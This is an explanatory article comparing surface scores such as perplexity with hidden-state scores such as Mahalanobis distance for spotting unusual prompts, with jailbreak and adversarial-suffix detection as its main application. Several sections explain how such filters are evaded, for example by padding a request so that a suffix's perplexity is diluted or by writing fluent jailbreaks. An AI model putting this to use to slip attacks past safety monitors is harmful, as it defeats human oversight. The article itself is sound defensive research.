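# Do prompts that look unusual also look unusual inside a language model?

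## Two ways a prompt can be unusual

A prompt is the text a person or program gives a language model to respond to. Most prompts are ordinary sentences, but people also paste in error logs, mix languages and make many typos, and researchers have written programs that search for strings no person would type. *Intriguing properties of language models* gives a harmless example of such a string, a jumble of Cyrillic and English fragments that gets the same answer from a model as the question "What are the risks of AI?"

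Much of the interest in such strings comes from security. A jailbreak is a prompt written or optimised to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use an adversarial suffix, a machine-optimised string appended to a request. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* describes these strings as mostly unintelligible. If they also look unusual inside the model, a developer could detect them by monitoring its internal activity, and a tester with too many candidate prompts could start with those that produce the most unusual activity.

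A prompt can be unusual in its text or in the numbers that a language model computes while processing it. These two measurements only partly agree, since a prompt can score high on one without scoring high on the other. Whether they agree also depends on the layer of the model, the kind of oddity, and the texts that count as normal. Few studies compare the two directly on current chat models, so much of the evidence comes from running different detectors on the same prompts and seeing which detectors flag them.

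### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unusualness" might become "un", "usual" and "ness"). Even a single token can make a model behave abnormally. In 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins described a set of such tokens for GPT-2 and GPT-3, many of which made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt under a setting that should always produce the same one.

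The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector using information from other tokens, which in most chat models are only the earlier ones. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer, so a 10-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 320 hidden states.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at each position into a probability for every token that could come next. After "She poured the tea into the", the token "cup" should get a high probability and "cathedral" a tiny one. The model writes its reply by repeatedly choosing a token according to these probabilities.

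Since each hidden state draws on the tokens before it, the one for the last token carries information about the whole prompt. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used this fact to compare three kinds of prompt in the model LLaMA2-7B: natural requests, random tokens, and gibberish that a program had optimised to produce a chosen output. A two-dimensional plot of the last hidden states showed a distinct cluster for each kind. So gibberish does leave a trace inside the model, and optimised gibberish leaves a different one from random gibberish. (A flattened plot like this is decent evidence that the groups differ. It is poor evidence of how far apart they are.)

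### Surface scores and internal scores

A surface score measures how unusual a prompt is as text. It can be a simple count of rare words, but more often it is based on surprisal, the negative log probability of a token given the tokens before it. In the example above, surprisal is low for "cup" and high for "cathedral". The most common surface score for prompts is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal over a text.

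An internal score measures how far a prompt's hidden states lie from those of a reference set, the texts that the experimenter treats as normal. Many studies use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the reference set's mean, scaled by how much the set varies in each direction. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computed the mean and variation separately for each layer, so each input gets one distance per layer and may be far from the reference set at one layer but close at another.

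Perplexity measures how unusual a text is from the probabilities a model outputs, not from the model's hidden states, so two prompts can have the same perplexity but quite different hidden states. The model used to compute perplexity also need not be the one that will answer the prompt. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) computed perplexity with a model they had trained to predict safe conversations. They computed Mahalanobis distances from the hidden states of a different model, a guard model (a separate classifier that labels whether a conversation is safe).

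Surface scores also differ somewhat from people's judgments of what is weird. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared surprisal with people's ratings of metaphor novelty and found only moderate correlations.

### Unusual compared with what?

A text is unusual only in comparison with other texts. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from a reference set by some stated measure, so changing the set can change whether the input counts as out-of-distribution. Perplexity also depends on a reference set, though a less visible one, because the model that computes it learned its probabilities from its training text.

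Feng and colleagues saw this when they machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and ran their detectors on them. They had set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate, meaning that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. On the Swahili conversations, the guard model alone flagged none, the guard model combined with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%.

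Then they added 20 safe Swahili samples to the set of normal texts used as the reference for the Mahalanobis distance. The jokes and the guard model stayed the same, but the 98.4% fell to 7.6%. The combination still caught 44.8% of misbehaving conversations, averaged over eight test sets (one of a familiar kind and seven of unfamiliar kinds).

The same problem occurs in ordinary English. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a detector based on hidden states to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on which of four chat models they used. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the normal prompts came from.

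### Correlation, AUROC and why equal detectors disagree

The most direct way to compare two scores is to check whether they put prompts in the same order. Four prompts, for example, make six pairs. If the surface score and the internal score rank the same prompt as odder in five pairs and different prompts in the sixth, Kendall's rank correlation is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Full agreement gives 1, an even split gives 0, and a complete reversal gives −1. *Local Topology Measures of Contextual Language Model Latent Spaces* (2024) is one of the few studies to make this kind of comparison. It compared several measures of the local geometry of hidden states with perplexity on collections of dialogue, and two of the main measures were only weakly correlated with perplexity. The study used a model that fills in masked words, so the finding is only suggestive for chat models.

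Most studies report something else, the AUROC, which grades one detector at a time. It is the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous item above a random normal one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose ten normal prompts have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and there are two anomalous prompts, P and Q. That makes 20 pairs of an anomalous prompt with a normal one. Now consider three detectors, and suppose for simplicity that each gives the normal prompts those same ten scores:

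| Detector | Score for P | Score for Q | Pairs in the right order | AUROC | Flagged above a threshold of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 4.5 | 10 + 4 = 14 of 20 | 0.70 | P |
| B | 4.5 | 10.5 | 4 + 10 = 14 of 20 | 0.70 | Q |
| C | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 + 7 = 14 of 20 | 0.70 | neither |

All three have the same AUROC and a false positive rate of 10%, since one normal prompt in ten scores above 9. Yet they flag different prompts. AUROC averages over every threshold and every kind of anomaly, so it doesn't show which individual anomalies a filter with a single threshold will catch.

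Two detectors can perform almost equally well on average but very differently on one kind of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues tested several detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks, using the chat model Llama-2. Two of the detectors use the model's internals. One tracks where a prompt's hidden states fall, layer by layer, among harmless and malicious examples. The other compares gradients, the adjustments that training would make to the model's weights. Their average AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.935 and 0.937. But at a nominal 5% false positive rate, the hidden-state detector caught 11% of one family of suffix attacks, while the gradient detector caught 81%.

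Perplexity over short stretches of the prompt, a surface score, did better than both on that family, detecting every suffix attack. Its average AUROC was only 0.574, not far above guessing, because it did worse on the other families, many of which read as fluent English.

The 11% also depends heavily on the threshold. When the researchers loosened it slightly, raising the hidden-state detector's false positive rate on their test prompts from 5.4% to 7.6%, the detector caught 100% of the family. Nearly all of the attacks had scored just below the original threshold, much as P and Q do under detector C.

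### The four combinations

A text can be odd on both scores, on either one alone, or on neither. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) report three of these four combinations in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They trained one model to summarise BBC news articles and another to translate between English and French, then gave each model texts from elsewhere. They measure perplexity on the summary or translation the model writes, not on the text it receives, so their measure is related to a prompt's surface score but not the same. Their internal score is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that subtracts how far the text is from a broad sample of web text.

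For the model trained on BBC news, informal stories from Reddit were unusual by both perplexity and the internal score. Perplexity separated them from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.909, and the internal score with 0.998. Almost any sensible measure will distinguish texts this far from the reference set.

Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail read much like BBC news to a human, but they looked unusual inside the model. Ren and colleagues' internal score distinguished them from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.958 using hidden states from the summary, and 0.828 using hidden states from the article. Perplexity scored 0.424, which is worse than guessing, because the model tended to find its own summaries of the unfamiliar articles slightly more predictable. This may be partly because it sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", which is fluent but useless as a summary.

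*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) provides a purer, more artificial case of the same combination. The experimenters gave models two copies of a sentence and disturbed the hidden states for one copy without changing its words. Models could often tell which copy was disturbed. But when it was the second copy, most models gave it a higher likelihood than the undisturbed one, so they cannot have identified it by its low probability.

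Legal text was unusual in neither way for the translation model. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.392 and the internal score had 0.389, so both rated the legal sentences as slightly more normal than the kind of text the model was trained on. The researchers had labelled the legal collection as out-of-distribution because it came from a different source. But nearly half of its distinct words (48.8%) also occurred in the training data, the largest overlap of any test set, so the legal text may not have been out-of-distribution in any way that affects the model.

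Text that is unusual only in its wording is the hardest combination to illustrate, and the best example is not clear-cut. Feng and colleagues tested replies full of extravagant flattery, such as gushing praise for a user who had asked whether spark plugs need calibrating. Many tokens in these replies have high perplexity, but in a two-dimensional plot the hidden states lay largely along the same line as those of familiar conversations. With one guard model, adding perplexity raised the share of flattering replies caught from 49.9% to 58.6%, while adding the Mahalanobis distance, an internal score, raised it only to 53.8%. The results show that a text full of improbable words can still look fairly routine by an internal score, though the two scores differed only in degree and the test covered a model's replies, not the prompts that people send.

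### Unusual does not mean harmful

None of these scores measures danger. A harmless Swahili joke is out-of-distribution for a detector with an English reference set. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their own detectors have the same limitation, since not all anomalous situations are unsafe.

The opposite error, missing a jailbreak, is more serious. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of jailbreak attempts in fluent language. The filter flagged none of them as unusual, although the jailbreak had succeeded in 346 (11.5%). The filter's designers had built it to catch garbled text and had warned that it fails on prompts written by people.

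## How the text is scored

Surface scores differ mainly in how much of the text they use. The simplest use each token alone, while others also use the tokens before or around it.

### Counting words and sequences

The simplest surface score is based on token frequency. If a token makes up a share f of the tokens in a reference set, its rarity is −log f, and a prompt's score is the average rarity of its tokens. Technical terms, unusual names and foreign words raise the score. Word order makes no difference, so "cup the into tea the poured she" gets the same score as "she poured the tea into the cup".

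*Broken-Token* (2025) estimates how common a prompt's text is without counting words. It divides the number of characters in the prompt by the number of tokens and treats a low result as a sign of disguised text. This works because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives a string its own token only if the string was common enough in the data used to build the tokenizer. Common words become single long tokens, while enciphered text breaks into many short ones. The method takes almost no computation, but it misses any attack written in everyday words.

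N-gram overlap takes some account of order. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Ren and colleagues compared the n-grams in two collections using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of n-grams found in both by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

For example, "she poured the tea into the cup" and "she poured the coffee into the cup" each contain six two-word sequences. They share four of the eight distinct sequences, so the similarity is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5.

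On this measure, news articles from other outlets were closer to the BBC training articles than Reddit stories and chat dialogues were. But it suits whole collections better than single prompts. A prompt has perhaps twenty n-grams and a reference set may have millions, so the similarity is near zero for every prompt. The share of the prompt's own n-grams that appear in the reference set, |A ∩ B| ÷ |A|, avoids this problem, but it still counts every missing n-gram equally, whether the n-gram is gibberish or just a new phrasing.

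An n-gram language model gives a graded score instead. It estimates each word's probability from the one or two words before it, and typically uses a shorter sequence when the longer one is missing from its counts. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) used such a model to check that its test texts differed from its training texts. Finnish was a difficult case, possibly because it builds long words out of many parts, which makes any particular sequence of words rare even in normal text.

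These models also fail to detect any oddity that depends on earlier context. In "the surgeon washed her hands and picked up the volcano", the last three words are ordinary by themselves and odd only because of the words before them.

### Surprisal and perplexity

A large language model can use all the earlier text. In symbols, the surprisal of token i is

sᵢ = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the model's probability. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of one in 10 has a surprisal of 2.3, and a token with a probability of one in 25,000 has a surprisal of 10.1.

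One surprising token is weak evidence that a prompt is unusual, since normal text contains many names and numbers that models can't reliably predict. The first token is especially hard to predict because nothing comes before it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* that their detector often flagged the first token by mistake, so they excluded it from the scoring.

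For a prompt of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp[(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ) ÷ t]

If every token had a probability of one in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Perplexity detects text that is improbable overall, but it is a poor measure of changes in meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports the perplexity of three sentences under GPT-2, a small model from 2019. "This film is good" scores 137, and "This film is bad" scores 237. "This film is goodd" scores 1,045, though it means the same as the first.

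Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran an early test of perplexity as a jailbreak detector. They generated 1,407 prompts with adversarial suffixes, using a published attack program called GCG, and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Many of the exceptions still had the program's starting suffix, a row of twenty exclamation marks, and scored below 18. A row of exclamation marks looks odd to a person, but after the first few the next one is easy to predict. (Alon and Kamfonas did not count these as real attacks.)

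They also scored 79 jailbreaks written by people, which had low perplexities like those of regular text. Some of their roughly 175,000 harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the suffix attacks. Many of these harmless prompts were very short, and the high scores tended to come from code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. So a threshold on perplexity alone would miss the jailbreaks written by people and block some harmless prompts.

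Alon and Kamfonas reduced the second problem by training a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. On test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 genuine suffix attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

### Why long prompts hide a suffix

Length helped the classifier because the perplexity of the suffix attacks fell predictably as prompts got longer. When Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length on logarithmic scales, the attacks lay along a straight line. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post written as a course project, closely reproduced their measurements and gave a simple explanation.

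Perplexity is an average, so a normal request dilutes a strange suffix. If the request has r tokens and the suffix has s, then

log PPL(whole) ≈ [r × log PPL(request) + s × log PPL(suffix)] ÷ (r + s)

The formula is approximate because it assumes the request doesn't affect the probabilities of the suffix tokens, which the post calls a big assumption.

Suppose the request has 14.5 tokens (an average over many prompts) and a perplexity of 10, and the suffix has 28 tokens and a perplexity of 25,000. The request contributes 14.5 × 2.303 = 33.4 and the suffix 28 × 10.127 = 283.5. Their sum, 316.9, divided by 42.5 tokens is 7.457, and exp(7.457) is about 1,730. With a longer request, the same suffix has much less effect:

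| Request length (tokens) | Suffix as a share of the prompt | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | 66% | about 1,730 |
| 20 | 58% | about 960 |
| 100 | 22% | about 55 |
| 500 | 5% | about 15 |

A request of 20 tokens is enough to bring the prompt's score below a threshold of 1,000. At 500 tokens the score looks normal, since most of the harmless reading passages in the post scored between 10 and 90.

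Simulated prompts based on these averages, with some random variation, almost exactly overlapped the real attacks in the plot. The post also found that as attack prompts approached 1,000 tokens, those with an optimised suffix became hard to distinguish from those with only exclamation marks.

The line on the plot probably comes from how perplexity is calculated, not from anything special about the suffixes. The two-number classifier's success may therefore not carry over to long prompts, because it learned from attacks of at most about 60 tokens. An attacker could get a suffix past a perplexity threshold just by writing a longer request.

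### Scoring a stretch at a time

One remedy is to compute perplexity over short windows of text and keep the highest value. In the example above, a 10-token window entirely within the suffix scores about 25,000, however long the request is. A window with five tokens from the request and five from the suffix scores √(10 × 25,000) = 500, so windows need to be short enough for at least one to fit inside the suffix.

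Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compared whole-prompt and windowed filters. They set each threshold at the highest value found in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so neither filter would flag those requests. Both filters caught essentially all the standard GCG suffixes. When the researchers made the attack program favour fluent suffixes, one setting got almost every attack past the whole-prompt filter but only 20% past the windowed one. (At that setting the suffixes had also stopped helping much with the jailbreak.)

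Scoring a prompt in windows flags more harmless prompts, because a long prompt contains many windows and one odd stretch is enough to trigger the filter. Averaged over five scoring models, the windowed filter flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions, compared with 6.3% for the whole-prompt filter. Jain and colleagues thought that blocking about one harmless request in ten would be unacceptable, though they saw some value in using the score to send prompts on for further checks.

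Hu and colleagues avoid fixed windows by labelling every token as normal or adversarial. Their method chooses the set of labels with the lowest total cost, which has three parts:

- A token labelled normal costs its surprisal.
- A token labelled adversarial costs a fixed amount, based on the idea that an attack program picks tokens at random.
- Each switch between the two labels costs an extra amount, λ.

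Suppose the fixed amount is 10 and λ is 20. Labelling a rare name with a surprisal of 16 in the middle of a normal sentence as adversarial would lower the total by 6, but switching there and back would add 40, so the name stays normal. Labelling a 28-token suffix with an average surprisal of 12 as adversarial would lower the total by 28 × 2 = 56 and add only 20, because the suffix runs to the end of the prompt and needs just one switch. The method therefore flags the suffix. It would do the same after a request of 500 tokens, because the request's tokens add the same amount whether or not the suffix is flagged.

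In a test on 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and 107 without, the method sorted every prompt correctly. The suffixes were unreadable text attached to plain English requests, which made them easier to detect. The method also located the suffixes quite accurately, which is a more distinctive result. Hu and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard similarity again, dividing the number of tokens in both the flagged stretch and the true suffix by the number in either. With the smallest version of GPT-2, the similarity was 0.879 at the default settings and 0.954 after tuning.

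The method would miss an attack whose tokens are individually probable, and the researchers say it may need revising if attack programs change.

### Surprisal compared with entropy

A token's surprisal can be high because the token is strange or because almost any token would have been hard to predict. After "My name is", every particular name is fairly improbable, but none is weird. Entropy measures this background uncertainty. It is the average surprisal of the next token if the model's own probabilities were used to pick it:

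Hᵢ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that could come at position i.

The blog post on surprisal and entropy subtracts one from the other and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size V:

(sᵢ − Hᵢ) ÷ log V

The difference is near 0 for a token that is about as surprising as expected. It is positive for an improbable token when the model gave most of the probability to a few others. In the post's attack prompts, typical values were around −0.2 for the requests and 0.5 for the suffixes, with little overlap. Surprisal alone, on the same scale, gave about 0.4 and 0.9. The difference therefore separates requests from suffixes somewhat better than surprisal does, but the post shows only how the values are distributed and does not test a detector on new prompts.

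Entropy can also be a signal itself. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, keep a running total of how far each token's entropy exceeds a baseline. The baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. If Zₜ is the standardised excess at token t, the total is

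Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

In normal text, positive and negative values of Z roughly cancel out and the total keeps returning to zero. A long run of raised entropy pushes the total up until it crosses a threshold. The total never goes below zero, so a long, predictable request can't offset the rise from a later suffix.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 attacks from five programs, several of which try to produce fluent suffixes, and on 1,012 harmless prompts with similar perplexities. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.51 across six open chat models. The best windowed version scored 0.77 to 0.91, and the running total of entropy scored 0.82 to 0.91. So prompts with similar overall perplexity can still differ in how unusual text is distributed within them.

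Keeping a running total seems to matter more than using entropy. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of surprisal did better (0.918) than one of entropy (0.878), and both did better than scoring single tokens (0.783 for surprisal and 0.706 for entropy).

These results don't quite match the blog post, where entropy was about the same in the requests and the suffixes. This may be because the post used GPT-2 and unreadable suffixes, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues used chat models and a mixture of attacks. But if entropy rises in fluent suffixes, subtracting it from surprisal would remove part of the signal.

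### The model that does the scoring

Any score based on probabilities depends on the model that supplies them. Jain and colleagues set the threshold the same way for each of their five scoring models, but the windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the ordinary instructions with one model and 16.2% with another.

Model size seems to matter less than one might expect for detecting obvious gibberish. All eight models that Hu and colleagues tried, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, sorted every prompt correctly. The larger models did better only at finding exactly where the suffix began and ended. Llama-2-7B scored 0.997 on this, and the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.954.

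Training data matters more when the normal text is varied. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, compared GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a larger model trained on more diverse data. GPT-2 gave worse results on languages other than English and raised the false positive rate by 6.1 percentage points. A model trained mostly on English web pages can assign low probabilities to the tokens of a normal sentence in another language.

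GPT-2 is also limited to 1,024 tokens at a time. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a system for detecting text that manipulates AI-generated rankings, runs GPT-2 over 10-token windows so that a long description can't dilute a short adversarial string's effect on the score. But it scores only the first 1,024 tokens, so this check would miss a string after that point.

### Current use

Despite these limits, GPT-2 remains a standard choice. *SALLIE* (2026) uses the average surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 model as a baseline for newer detectors.

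Recent tests suggest that perplexity is useful mainly against unreadable attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it on malicious instructions hidden in emails that an AI assistant retrieves. Perplexity worked extremely well against an attack program that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produces readable text.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) found an even weaker effect on web documents rewritten to influence AI search results without changing the facts. Across all the test queries, a GPT-2 filter removed eight manipulated documents from the top five results, but four other manipulated documents took their places, so the total fell only from 345 to 341. GPT-2 is much older than the answering models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but a newer scoring model might not have helped much because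 the rewritten documents were often at least as fluent as the originals.

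## How the hidden states are scored

An experimenter can compute perplexity with only a prompt and a language model, because the model gives every token a probability. The model doesn't give a probability to a hidden state, which is a vector of, for example, 4,096 numbers. To judge how unusual one is, the experimenter has to collect hidden states from normal texts and measure how far the new one lies from them.

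### The procedure

Most internal scores follow the same steps:

1. Choose a reference set, such as 10,000 ordinary instructions.
2. Choose a layer, or a way to combine several layers.
3. Choose a token position (often the last token) or a pooling rule, which turns the hidden states of all the tokens into one vector, usually by averaging them.
4. Run the model on every reference text and store the resulting vectors.
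5. Fit a description of those vectors, such as their mean and how much they vary in each direction.
6. Run the model on the new prompt and compute how far its vector lies from that description.

A filter also needs a threshold, usually a high percentile of the scores that normal texts receive.

None of these steps needs examples of attacks, unlike a probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states from labelled examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues argue in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) that this matters because new jailbreaks and kinds of harm keep appearing, and a classifier trained on the old ones may miss them.

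### Mahalanobis distance

Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a gap of 10 may be routine in one direction and very unusual in another. Euclidean (straight-line) distance doesn't account for this, because it treats every direction alike. For a single number, the gap is usually divided by the standard deviation to correct for spread. Mahalanobis distance makes the same correction for many directions at once.

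Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, x and y. In the reference set both have a mean of 0, x has a variance of 100, y has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. The standard deviations are then 10 and 1, and the distance of a new point from the mean is

d = √(x² ÷ 100 + y² ÷ 1)

| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 5 |

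The point that is closer in a straight line is the odder of the two, because the reference set hardly varies in that direction.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for numbers that rise and fall together. Suppose x and y each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because x and y rarely move in opposite directions.

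The general formula is

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where h is the new hidden state, μ is the mean of the reference set, and Σ is its covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, does the work of dividing by the variances.

The formula comes from the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In k dimensions, a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ has the density

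p(h) = (2π)^(−k/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp[−d(h)² ÷ 2]

Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(h) = d(h)² ÷ 2 + constant

The constant depends only on k and Σ, so it is the same for every prompt. Ranking prompts by Mahalanobis distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how improbable their hidden states are under the Gaussian. In the table above, half the squared distance is 0.5 for (10, 0) and 12.5 for (0, 5). The density at (0, 5) is lower by a factor of e¹², or about 163,000. (Some researchers, including Ren and colleagues, leave out the square root. This changes the numbers but not the order, so the AUROC stays the same.)

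An internal score such as Mahalanobis distance resembles surprisal in that both are negative logarithms of a probability or density. But surprisal uses the probabilities that the language model assigns to tokens, while Mahalanobis distance uses a bell curve that the experimenter fits to the model's hidden states, so there is no mathematical reason for them to agree.

### Subtracting a background

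A text can be far from the reference set for reasons that have little to do with the oddity an experimenter wants to detect. Relative Mahalanobis distance tries to correct for this by subtracting the text's distance from a broad background set:

relative distance = d²(reference) − d²

Suppose two texts both have a squared distance of 50 from the reference set. The first has a squared distance of 60 from the background, so its relative distance is −10, and it fits the reference set better than it fits text in general. The second has a squared distance of 20 from the background, so its relative distance is +30. Since each squared distance is a negative log likelihood apart from a constant, the difference shows which of two Gaussians fits the hidden state better.

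Ren and colleagues averaged the final-layer hidden states over each text and fitted the background Gaussian for their news summariser to 10,000 web documents. When applied to the articles' hidden states, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 for distinguishing CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones. For Reddit stories, which were already easy to distinguish, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.998. In the translation test, the AUROC for noisy Reddit comments rose from 0.668 to 0.943.

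The correction lowered the AUROC from 0.511 to 0.389 for the legal sentences that shared many words with the training data. It might not help much with gibberish either, because gibberish may be about as far from ordinary web text as it is from the reference set. Ren and colleagues tested only natural text, so their results don't settle this.

They also trained a classifier to tell the reference set from the background. It distinguished the CNN and Daily Mail articles almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997, but gave similar scores to unfamiliar news and casual dialogue. The relative distance placed unfamiliar news between the BBC articles and the dialogue. That gradation may matter more than the classifier's higher AUROC when ranking prompts by how unusual they are.

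### Several clusters treated as one

A single mean describes a single cluster well, but a reference set of chat prompts may contain code, recipes, mathematics and letters, and their hidden states may form several separate clusters.

Suppose six reference texts have hidden states of one number each: −11, −10, −9, 9, 10 and 11. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is about 10. A new prompt at 0 gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the most normal score possible, although the closest reference text is 9 away. A prompt at 10, in the middle of a cluster, gets a distance of about 1 and so is scored as more unusual.

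In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) found this kind of structure in translation models. Their two-dimensional plots of hidden states show several clusters, and they conclude that distance from a single mean is unsuitable for models that generate text. The plots are good evidence that the clusters exist, but they don't measure how much the clusters hurt detection. Chen and colleagues' results, described below, suggest that the effect can be modest. With a very mixed reference set, plain Mahalanobis distance still had an average AUROC of 0.893 across five chat models.

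If the reference texts have labels, one remedy is to give each class its own mean. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues did this for requests to a digital assistant in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021). They scored each request by its distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. On a dataset with 150 kinds of request, this distance gave an AUROC of 0.984 with the model RoBERTa, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's confidence.

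The method suited their model because they had fine-tuned it to sort the requests into classes, which pulled each class into a tight cluster far from the others. Chat prompts don't usually come with class labels. Even with labels, the detector made mistakes on new requests that were related to a known class. It accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar, although the only class about text messages covered sending them.

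Nearest-neighbour scoring needs neither a mean nor labels. The score is the distance from the new hidden state to the closest one in the reference set, so the prompt at 0 in the example above gets 9 and the prompt at 10 gets 0. Many versions use the fifth or tenth closest instead, so that one stray reference text can't make everything around it look normal. The drawback is that the experimenter has to store the whole reference set and search it for every prompt. (One form of surprise adequacy, a score for choosing test inputs, also uses nearest neighbours.)

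Darrin and colleagues applied nearest-neighbour scoring to a model's output probabilities. They averaged the next-token probabilities over each generated text and compared that average with the closest one in the reference set. This works even when a developer can't see the hidden states, and the closest reference text helps a reviewer understand the detector's score. There is less evidence for nearest-neighbour scoring on the hidden states of chat models. Chen and colleagues mention the method but leave it out of their comparison.

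A Gaussian mixture fits several bell curves instead of one, and a prompt scores high if it is improbable under all of them combined.

### Too few samples for the covariance

A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. Hidden states from 200 reference texts vary in at most 199 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in the remaining dimensions and the matrix has no inverse.

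More texts make it possible to compute the inverse, but it can still be unreliable. By chance, the reference texts will vary too little in some directions, which makes harmless new prompts look strange. For example, if the true variance in one direction is 1 but the estimate is 0.01, a normal deviation of 1 contributes a distance of 10 instead of 1.

There are several partial remedies:

- Adding a small constant to every variance keeps the narrowest directions from dominating the score.
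- Shrinkage blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one, in which every direction has the same variance. With 10% of the weight on an average variance of 1, the estimate of 0.01 becomes 0.109 and the distance falls from 10 to about 3.
- A diagonal Mahalanobis distance ignores correlations, which leaves only 4,096 variances to estimate. It would give (2, 2) and (2, −2) in the correlation example the same score of 2.8.

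Fitting a separate covariance matrix to each cluster makes the shortage worse, because each cluster contains only part of the reference set.

### Scoring the change at each layer

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) use two of these remedies in a method that needs only 200 normal examples. Their method scores how the last token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next. They expect these changes to be fairly regular on normal prompts and to include abnormal jumps when a prompt pushes the model towards misbehaviour.

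For each layer ℓ, the method first computes the change

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

The method then computes the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of that change from the changes in the 200 examples. This reduces thousands of numbers to one score per layer, or 32 scores for Llama-3-8B. Since typical scores differ between layers, it subtracts each layer's mean score and divides by the standard deviation of that layer's scores.

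Finally, it computes a second Mahalanobis distance, with shrinkage, on the list of layer scores. Estimating a covariance matrix from 200 examples is much more realistic for 32 numbers than for 4,096. This distance accounts for correlations between layers, so it is large when a prompt breaks the usual pattern across them, for example by scoring high at one layer but normal at a closely related one.

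Min and colleagues leave out one example at a time, refit the final covariance matrix without it, and score it. Including the example in the fit would make it look too normal. They then set the threshold at the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

In tests on four chat models, the method flagged 65.5% to 99% of prompts with GCG suffixes, 92% to 100% of prompts from a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, and 62% to 100% of milder role-play prompts. The false positive rate in the jailbreak tests was 13% to 22%, above the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small number of examples. The leave-one-out step may also contribute because, as they describe it, it doesn't re-estimate the means and standard deviations from the earlier stages.

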